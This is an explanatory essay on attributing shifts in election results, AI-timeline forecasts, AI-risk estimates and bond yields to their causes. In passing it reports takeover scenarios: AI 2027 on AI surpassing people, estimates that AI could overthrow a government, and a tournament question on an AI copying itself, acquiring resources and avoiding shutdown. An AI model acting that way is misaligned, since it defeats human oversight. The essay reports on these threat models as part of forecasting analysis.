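The letter may have set Clinton back by a lasting point or so, which could have been enough to change the result. Polls are too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect of that size, so the evidence does not justify "almost certainly".

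### When everything was decisive

Many people decide whether something caused an election result by asking whether the result would have been different without it. In a close race, many things pass this test.

Suppose a candidate loses by 0.8 points. A scandal, a weak advertising campaign and bad weather each reduced her margin by one point, and a third-party candidate reduced it by 1.5. She would have won if any one of these had been absent, so four commentators can each name a different decisive cause and all be right. If she had lost by eight points, the same four factors could have had the same effects and none would have been decisive. Whether a factor is decisive therefore depends as much on how close the race was as on how important the factor was.

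In 2016, the order of names on the ballot could have decided one state, Michigan. Kennedy and colleagues report that the candidate listed first gains roughly a third of a percentage point. Trump was listed first on every Michigan ballot and won the state by 0.2 points. Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president, and the order of names was not the main reason Trump won there.

Mother Jones argued that the letter differed from the smaller factors because it made the race close, and that none of them would have mattered without it. By its account, Clinton led by six points, the letter cost her three, and Trump gained one more in the last few days, so she won the national vote by two points and lost the presidency. But by the same numbers, the letter would not have been enough without Trump's late gain. Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than a point each, so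 a national lead of three points would probably just have carried all three. Both the letter and the late gain pass the test, and so do many other things that cost her a point.

Asking how many votes each factor moved is more informative than asking whether it was decisive. The letter, at three points, would have done three times as much damage as the late gain, even though both were decisive. But the number of votes is much harder to establish than whether the race was close. The Center for Politics pointed out that a presidential election has no control group when it discussed whether Bernie Sanders's challenge for the Democratic nomination had put Trump in the White House.

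### The "moral values" election of 2004

Within a day of George W. Bush's re-election in November 2004, journalists were attributing it to voters' concern about moral values. "Forget Iraq. Forget terrorism. Forget the economy," Religion News Service (2004) wrote, naming moral values as the biggest factor. Eleven states had also voted to ban gay marriage. The explanation rested largely on one exit-poll question, which asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list of seven. Moral values came first with 22%, and 80% of the people who chose it had voted for Bush.

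*Moral Issues and Voter Decision Making in the 2004 Presidential Election* (Hillygus and Shields 2005) reproduces the exit-poll figures. Multiplying each issue's share of voters by Bush's lead among those voters gives the points that issue contributed to his national margin.

| Most important issue | Share of voters | Bush | Kerry | Contribution to Bush's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 22% | 80% | 18% | +13.6 points |
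| Economy and jobs | 20% | 18% | 80% | −12.4 |
| Terrorism | 19% | 86% | 14% | +13.7 |
| Iraq | 15% | 26% | 73% | −7.1 |
| Health care | 8% | 23% | 77% | −4.3 |
| Taxes | 5% | 57% | 43% | +0.7 |
| Education | 4% | 26% | 73% | −1.9 |

The contributions add up to about 2.4 points, close to Bush's actual lead. Terrorism contributed as much as moral values, and 34% of voters chose one of the two national security issues, Iraq and terrorism. Moral values came top partly because the list split national security in two. The ranking is also a poor guide to who won. In Minnesota, 24% of voters chose moral values, more than in the country as a whole, but the state voted for Bush's opponent, John Kerry.

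In *The New York Times*, Gary Langer, who directed polling at ABC News, criticised the question because six of the items were specific issues and "moral values" was not, as Mystery Pollster reported. People could choose it because they opposed abortion, thought Kerry changed his mind too often, or disapproved of the war.

To test how much the list mattered, Pew interviewed voters again after the election and randomly split them into two groups (Mystery Pollster, 2004). One group chose from the exit poll's list, and 27% picked moral values, more than picked anything else. The other group answered in their own words, and 27% named Iraq, 14% the economy and only 9% moral values (Althouse, *Resurveying about that "moral values" motivation*, 2004). When Pew asked the people who had picked moral values from the list what they meant, only slightly more than four in ten mentioned social issues.

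Hillygus and Shields then measured how well each issue predicted individual votes in a survey of more than 2,800 people, after allowing for party, ideology, income, race and sex. Voters who most supported Bush's position on Iraq were 74 percentage points more likely to vote for him than those who most opposed it. The difference was 69 points for the economy, 24 for abortion and 22 for gay marriage. Neither abortion nor gay marriage had a detectable effect among independents, in the most closely contested states, or in states voting on gay marriage.

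Their survey came after the election, and some voters may have decided that the war was worthwhile because they supported Bush, so the 74 points probably overstate how much the war itself changed votes. But loyal supporters could also have adopted Bush's view on gay marriage, and opinions on that issue still predicted votes much less well than opinions on the war did.

Some researchers think the correction went too far. Schuman (2006), in *The Validity of the 2004 "Moral Values" Question*, accepted that moral values had not decided the election but argued that the question may still have identified something important. William Galston argued in the magazine America (2005) that values had been unusually influential among particular groups, which national averages can hide. A later analysis of survey data, *Changing Horses in Wartime*, concluded that an increase in the number of strong Republicans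 had secured Bush's victory, and that cultural issues had helped him keep votes he might have lost over the unpopular war. The exit-poll answer was therefore evidence about some voters, but the press had used it to explain the whole result.

### How a result becomes a mandate

Winners have a reason to prefer explanations that support their plans. A president who says voters chose him for his tax policy can claim a *mandate*, an instruction from voters to carry it out. Hillygus and Shields mention evangelical leaders who called on Bush to reward them for a victory they believed they had provided.

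A vote for a candidate is weak evidence of support for any one policy. An example is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after a political scientist who wrote about parties in the early twentieth century. Suppose five people vote on two parties that disagree about taxes, schools and defence. Ann agrees with the Blue party only on taxes and defence, Ben only on taxes and schools, and Cara only on schools and defence. All three vote Blue. Dan and Eve agree with the Red party on everything and vote Red. Blue wins by three votes to two, but on each issue, three of the five voters prefer Red's policy. On taxes, for example, those three are Cara, Dan and Eve.

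In *Interpreting Elections* (1983), Stanley Kelley proposed testing claims of a mandate against the reasons voters gave in surveys. By this standard, even a landslide can be a weak endorsement, because many of the winner's voters may have only slightly preferred him. In *The Construction of Electoral Mandates* (1998), a study of Canadian news coverage, Matthew Mendelsohn treated mandates as interpretations that the media help create after the vote.

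When the Republicans took control of Congress in 1994, the press called it a revolution. Andrew Kohut, who ran Pew's polling, said in WNYC Studios' *Story of the Moral* that the exit polls had shown discontent with how the Democrats were running Washington, but no shift in ideology. An interpretation can affect policy even if it is wrong. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson found that after the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which politicians and journalists widely read as mandates, members of Congress temporarily shifted their voting in the direction the electorate had supposedly demanded.

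### What the voter files showed about 2024

Trump beat Kamala Harris by 1.5 points in November 2024. In the first days after the election, many people said Democrats had stayed at home, because Harris seemed to have received well over ten million fewer votes than Joe Biden had in 2020. Much of that gap came from votes that officials had not yet counted, especially in California. The final gap was about six million votes.

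In 2004, commentators mistakenly took the issue that voters chose most often in exit polls as the explanation for the result. They could have done the same in 2024. About 34% of voters chose the state of democracy as the most important issue, slightly more than chose the economy, and roughly four-fifths of those who chose democracy voted for Harris. Hardly anyone concluded that democracy had decided the election, presumably because Harris lost, whereas the top issue in 2004 had favored the winner.

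Better evidence came from voter files, which are official records of who voted but not whom they voted for. Pew matched these records to a panel of people who had told it their choices in both elections, and published the results in June 2025. The Democratic data firm Catalist, which builds its estimates from voter files, published an analysis in May.

Pew found that 15% of Biden's 2020 voters did not vote in 2024, compared with 11% of Trump's. About 5% of Biden's voters switched to Trump, and 3% of Trump's switched to Harris. Biden had received about 81 million votes and Trump about 74 million, so unequal turnout shifted the margin toward Trump by about four million votes. A net 1.8 million people switched to Trump, and each changed the margin by two votes, which shifted it by about another 3.7 million. These figures are rough, because they use rounded percentages and ignore voters who had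 died, but they suggest that staying home and switching sides affected the margin about equally.

There is less evidence that higher turnout would have won Harris the election. When Pew asked non-voters whom they would have chosen, 44% said Trump and 40% said Harris. Some non-voters were former Biden voters, but many of the others supported Trump.

The early reports of a shift among Hispanic voters held up much better. Pew found that Harris won them 51% to 48%, while Biden had won them 61% to 36%. Catalist put the Democratic share at 54%, down from 63%. The two sources' estimates of the Democratic share differ by two or three points, but both show a large drop.

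None of this explains why people changed, but comparison with other countries can help. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* calculated in November 2024 that the governing party had lost vote share in every developed country that had held a national election that year, for the first time in almost 120 years of records. This supports a common cause, such as the inflation that followed the pandemic, over explanations that apply only to the United States, such as Harris's choice of running mate. But the countries had more in common than inflation, so the comparison can't show which common cause was responsible. The pattern also wasn't universal, since Mexico's governing party won the presidency with a larger share than in 2018.

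Comparing American states helps test whether Harris lost because of her campaign. The national margin moved six points toward Trump between 2020 and 2024, but in the seven most contested states, where the campaigns spent most of their money, it moved an average of about 3.5 points. If her campaign had driven voters away, the swing should have been larger where people saw more of it. The comparison is imperfect, because the contested states differ from California and New York in other ways, but it suggests that her campaign helped her, though not enough to win.

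The two voter-file studies took more than six months to appear, so explanations published in the weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections could not yet be checked the same way. Past results and district maps can be checked sooner. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, so a loss needs no special explanation unless it is unusually large. Several states, including Texas and California, also redrew their congressional districts before the 2026 vote. New boundaries can move a seat from one party to the other even if everyone votes as they did before, so the change in vote share is a better guide to voters' opinions than the change in seats.

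## Why do forecasts about AI timelines and AI risk shift?

In April 2022, the forecast date for the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions of future events, fell by six years, to 2036. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Observers attributed the change to several new research papers.

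The papers may have changed some minds. But the number of people forecasting on the question had also grown by about 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. As with the polls after Obama's first debate in 2012, the forecast could have moved because different people were answering.

Suppose each person gave one date and every date counted equally. The median date of the 284 regulars was 2042. For the median of all 354 people to be 2036, about 177 of them had to name 2036 or earlier. If all 70 newcomers did, the other 107 could be regulars who had thought so all along. That is 38% of the regulars, which is consistent with their median of 2042. The overall date would then fall by six years without any regular changing their mind. The people discussing the drop could not see individual forecasts, so they could not tell whether this had happened. Anyone with the records could check by recalculating the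 median for the 284 regulars alone.

Metaculus combines forecasts in a way that gives newcomers extra influence. It describes its headline number as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. If this formula applied in April 2022, the newest 24 of the 354 forecasts carried half the total weight, and the newest 70 carried about 87%. When regulars revised their dates after reading the papers, their forecasts would also have been among the newest, so the formula magnifies real changes of mind too. A regular can even move the headline date by resubmitting an old forecast unchanged.

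The event was also narrower than most readers would have assumed, because the question required only a single system that could pass four tests. One commenter pointed out that AI had almost passed all four already, and that passing them would not be enough to automate all human work. The forecast date had swung widely before, from 2032 in 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, so even after the drop it was later than it had been two years earlier.

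### Dating the turn

Nearly a year later, people were still trying to explain the change of direction. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported the latest dates on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter plotted the history of Metaculus's stricter AGI question. The predicted date had moved later throughout 2021, then turned sharply earlier. The writer Gwern put the turning point at about December 2021 but could not think of an event to explain it, because the obvious candidates, such as the papers on Google's PaLM model and DeepMind's Chinchilla, came out after January 2022.

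Another commenter replied that the forecasts were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, and suggested that the cause was instead growing interest in getting models to write out their reasoning step by step. The same problem arose with the Comey letter, where a three-day shift in the polling average changed which event got the blame.

A trend in a forecast is also a poor guide to where the forecast will go next, because a good forecast would already include any change its makers could foresee. The commenter who made the plot found that the predicted date had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and that on a straight line through the data, the predicted date would equal the current date in October 2025. A line through only the forecasts from 2022 onward put that point at 31 October 2023.

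### How a median date slips

A forecast date can also move just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant arrival rate of 7% a year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−0.07t), which falls to one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.07, or about 9.9 years. Her median date is therefore late 2035 at the start of 2026, and late 2036 a year later if AGI has still not arrived.

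If AGI does not arrive in 2026, she still thinks the rate is 7%, so at the start of 2027 her median is again 9.9 years away, in late 2036. A newspaper could report that she had delayed her forecast by a year, though she has not changed her estimate of the rate.

Her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed deadline behaves like a martingale, even though her median arrival date does not. At the start of 2026, she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. There is about a 7% chance that it arrives during 2026, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 93% chance that it does not, which would lower it to 46%. The probability-weighted average is still 50%.

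The size of the slip depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening in the time that has passed. If she gave it probability p and it did not happen, her new median is the date by which she had previously put the chance at 50% plus half of p. With a 7% chance for the year, that is her old 53.5% date, a year later than her old median. Someone who had given the year only a 2% chance moves to the old 51% date, which may be only a few weeks later. So when a forecaster who gave this year almost no chance moves the median back by a full year, there must be another reason.

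A forecast date that keeps slipping eventually counts against the forecaster. If the rate really were 7% a year, there would be only a 12% chance of 30 years passing without AGI.

### AI 2027 in the newspapers

The most widely reported change in AI forecasts concerned *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published that April. It describes in detail how AI might take over AI research in 2027 and soon surpass people at everything. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

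In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model*, which predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers followed.

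The AI Futures Project's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists three errors in the coverage. Some newspapers implied that the group was confident AI would reach a milestone such as AGI in 2027, which it had never been. Several compared the group's old *modal* date, the single most likely year, with new figures based on medians. They also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the default settings came from his co-author Eli Lifland. The group admitted the comparison was tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

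The mode and median of an AGI forecast can be years apart, because AGI could take much longer than expected but can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50%.

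Writing a scenario step by step can produce a date even earlier than the most likely one. Suppose AGI requires five consecutive steps, each of which most likely takes four months but takes eight on average because some steps run long. A writer who gives every step its most likely length gets a total of 20 months. But if the steps are independent and their lengths follow a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, the most likely total is 36 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, though they then scrapped that version and started over the same way, and they were aiming for a realistic date.

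Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI 2027 scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the most likely year. The group added a note explaining this in November 2025.

Each forecaster's median moved much less than the newspapers suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new date would give a delay of about eight years, but neither of them moved his median that far.

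Nine months had passed, so some of the change could be slippage. But slippage could account for at most nine months of Kokotajlo's two-and-a-half-year shift, unless he thought AGI became less likely with each year that passed.

### The series and the reasons

The group also published the history of both men's medians, which is unusually complete.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons on record |
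|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown | Estimated later from Kokotajlo's 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown | Estimated later from Kokotajlo's 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown | None given |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland discounted AI researchers' early dates |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two tests of AI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland forgets exactly, but probably faster progress than he expected |
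| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland forgets, but partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | An early version of the group's model, and high AI scores on a research test |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland: the group's models |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
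| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with each man's own adjustments |

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI fell by 20 years between 2018 and early 2020 because he raised the probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% to 40%. When a forecaster spreads probability thinly over many decades, a modest change of mind moves the median a long way. Part of the next 20-year drop may have come from forecasting a different event. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a date for the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turned out, and this could come before AGI.

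Lifland's notes are valuable because he admits what he does not know. He wrote that he had forgotten why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. If a reporter asked, most forecasters would probably give a better-sounding reason, such as a new model released that spring.

Kokotajlo said in February 2025 that Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gap between test scores and real work had convinced him. He added that it had probably done so because earlier events, such as slower gains from simply training larger models, had already shaped his intuitions. If so, an observer who attributes his change of mind to the argument alone would date it correctly but miss part of the cause.

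### Back to 2027

The dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

In August the dates became only slightly earlier, but AI Futures Project changed what they meant. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI companies would go as fast as technically possible. Before that, the group had not been clear about whether it was allowing for slowdowns, such as government intervention, and some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would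 delay it well past 2030. Her overall forecast is then a 35% chance of AGI by 2030. If she starts publishing only the forecast that assumes no slowdown, the figure rises to 50% even though her beliefs haven't changed.

The largest change came in November. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the milestone would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

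Lifland and colleagues named METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest single reason their forecasts shifted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced the report after its staff spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

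The reason fits the timing, since they published five days after METR did, and the August forecast shows that the result surprised them. How far a surprising measurement should move a forecast is still an open question. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when it was not real, the forecaster should raise her estimate only to 20%. If METR would do so only 2% of the time, she should raise it to 56%.

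METR's error rate is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Besides the report, Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of these extrapolated Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI was doing.

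### Why forecasters move together

Many other forecasters changed direction at the same times. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts the dates of 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and then most of those who changed during 2025 moved them later. Everyone who changed between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

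If ten forecasters reached their conclusions independently, and each was equally likely to move either way, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be 1 in 512. But forecasters who see the same strong evidence should move together, so their agreement does not show that they copied one another, and it adds little to the evidence they share. The chart leaves out forecasters who did not publish a second forecast, and people who have not changed their minds have less reason to publish one.

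The same news can even move good forecasters in opposite directions. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months over several years, and perhaps every four months more recently. Lifland thought the right response depended on a person's earlier forecast. He thought Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, should go down a little, while someone at 10% or less should probably go up. Lifland himself was at 20% to 25% and would stay about the same. The three forecasts would then end up closer together. After METR's November 2026 report, by contrast, the forecasters who commented mostly moved the same way.

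Forecasters also use one another's opinions as evidence, as the August update shows. The group's simplest model needed an estimate of how fast AI's help to programmers was growing. Kokotajlo said that surveys of Anthropic's staff implied the gain was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. With his other inputs, the gain needed a little over four doublings to reach the level of an Automated Coder, so using five months moved the model's date for that milestone from about 15 months away to about 21.

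This may have improved his forecast. The survey figures were shaky, because one came from 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one averaged the answers differently. But treating Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three separate votes for the date counts some opinions twice. Deference also makes forecasters look more certain as a group. If three of them say 2030, 2034 and 2038, and each moves halfway toward their average, they will say 2032, 2034 and 2036 without having learned anything about AI.

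Forecasting methods can agree because their inputs reflect the same views. In August, three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave almost the same date, and Kokotajlo thought this justified somewhat more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

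Social influence without argument is harder to detect. Lifland's note about spending time around people with shorter timelines is some evidence of it, but those people may also have given him good reasons. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people in AI safety and related communities have converged on the view that AI will soon improve itself and quickly surpass people. Some of them joined because they already believed this. Lifland worried about this selection in 2021, when he treated people in the field as biased toward early dates.

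Forecasts sometimes shift without an outside cause. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described their views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this after more careful thought and moved to slightly later dates, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection." Someone who saw only the two forecasts would probably have looked for news to explain the change.

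Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should be earlier but thinks that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up for months. If so, METR's report explains when they changed their minds better than why. The change would resemble the slow revisions that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts, where forecasters might still be adjusting in June to news from March.

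### Testing Dwarkesh Patel's reasons

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, also changed his mind in public that month. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explains that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, and that he now expects AI better than the best human experts in every field by 2030. He offers several reasons:

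- AI had gone from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.
- METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- The heaviest users of AI among OpenAI's researchers had gone from using about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.
- Anthropic had reported that its AI model led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

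Patel says his views changed over the previous three months. METR published its report eight days before his essay, so it can't have caused most of that change, though it may have made him more confident. The mathematical results and the companies' figures came out earlier, so they fit the dates better.

His memory of his earlier view also matches the record. In June 2025 he had published even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. So he was not exaggerating his former scepticism, as people easily do in hindsight. But the move from 2032 to 2030 is much smaller than the essay's tone suggests, even allowing for superintelligence being a harder milestone.

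It is harder to see how the mathematics answered Patel's original objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that AI models were less useful because they could not learn as people do. He still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything, but he no longer thinks this will stop them from improving AI itself, because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check. The mathematics supports that argument only if the two fields are alike in this respect. One critic replied that much of AI research is deciding what to measure.

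Patel also disclosed that he had been debating the question with guests for months, and that three people had worked on much of the essay with him. One of them, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Larsen may have supplied good evidence, or he may have influenced which evidence Patel included.

Other people saw the same results and drew different conclusions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a late-November conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The evidence of autumn 2026 therefore doesn't fully explain Patel's change of view without the argument that AI research resembles mathematics.

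### Estimates of the risk of catastrophe

Public estimates of the danger from AI are even harder to compare over time, because people rarely give them for the same event. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave new estimates in November 2026. He gave a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his view of the overall danger as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

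The 50% is close to the 46% chance Christiano gave in April 2023 that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The two estimates have different conditions, so it is unclear whether the four-point rise reflects a change in his view. His view of the timing did change. In October 2023 he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. That is harder than overthrowing a government, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between the forecasts.

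A change in AI timelines can greatly change short-term risk estimates while barely changing long-term ones. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If news raises the chance that it arrives within five years from 5% to 50%, the risk over those five years rises from 1% to 10%. If the same news raises the chance that it arrives by 2100 from 90% to 98%, the risk by 2100 rises only from 18% to about 20%. A reporter who compares the old estimate for 2100 with the new five-year estimate would wrongly conclude that the risk had nearly halved.

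The wording of a question can change a forecast more than any news does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A sceptic's published estimate could therefore rise from 0.12% to 30% because the question changed, without any change in belief.

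After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much toward the other. The group also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 points between the two sides by only about one point. So if a sceptic's estimate jumped by ten points after such a finding, the finding would explain only part of the jump.

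An earlier tournament by the institute recorded forecasts and arguments from 169 people over several months in 2022. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups did not converge, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments.

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on such short-term questions and estimates of extinction risk. So the error is a reason to revise forecasts of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about which group was right about extinction.

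The 2022 estimates may also be out of date. Comparing them with what Christiano or any other individual said in 2026 would compare different people as well as different years. The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same group of more than 300 experts every month and asking for written reasons. It has mostly asked about AI progress and its effects on work, science and the economy. Asking the panel the same question before and after METR's report would show how far the experts' forecasts had moved, and their written reasons would show how many mentioned the report.

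## What do asset prices say about investors' beliefs on AI?

Investors lose money when they are wrong about AI, whereas forecasters seldom lose more than some reputation, so some economists look for beliefs about AI in the prices of bonds and shares. The share prices of AI companies are an imperfect measure because they depend on each company's profits as well as on the future of AI. Government bonds have no direct connection to AI, but if investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, that should change how much they want money in thirty years, and so what they will pay for a thirty-year bond.

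### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

A *real interest rate* is an interest rate minus inflation. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if people expected very powerful AI soon, long-term real rates would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, and someone who expects to be dead by then also has little reason to save. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so the rate rises until lending matches borrowing.

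Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) concludes that investors either thought transformative AI unlikely within those 30 to 50 years or were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The usual formula behind the argument is roughly:

real rate = ρ + γ × g + δ − u

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in consumption each year, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. δ is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless. Extinction would be such an event, but so would abundance so great that nobody needed savings, so we can't tell from a bond price whether investors fear the first or hope for the second. The last term, u, is the effect of uncertainty. People who are unsure how rich they will be save more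 in case things go badly, which lowers the rate.

If γ is 1 and investors learn that growth will jump from 2% to 11% a year twenty years from now, the yearly real rate on a thirty-year bond should rise by about 3 percentage points, because the extra nine points of growth apply only to the last ten years. If investors give the jump only a 50% chance, the rate should rise by about 1.2 points, less than half as much, because they also save for the possibility that the jump never comes.

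The formula leaves out a lot. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it includes new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. People who expect to be rich may still want to save so they can buy goods that don't exist yet.

The effect of AI expectations on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of the economy before AI takes over most work, with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and expecting this raises interest rates substantially. In the other model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to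 11% and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence about investors' expectations than the formula suggests. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the three economists who made the original argument, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not reflected in interest rates.

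### Thirty model releases

Government deficits, central banks and ageing populations all affect the level of interest rates, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Changes over a few weeks are easier to study. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) measures how American government bond yields changed around major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025.

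The study covers 30 release dates of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies most often near the top of a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Around these dates, bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still below their earlier level six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%.

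Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, and note that METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But seven days before is too late to explain when the fall began, and a handful of testers would have had to influence one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. Rumours could have spread more widely, or something else that tends to happen before releases could have lowered yields.

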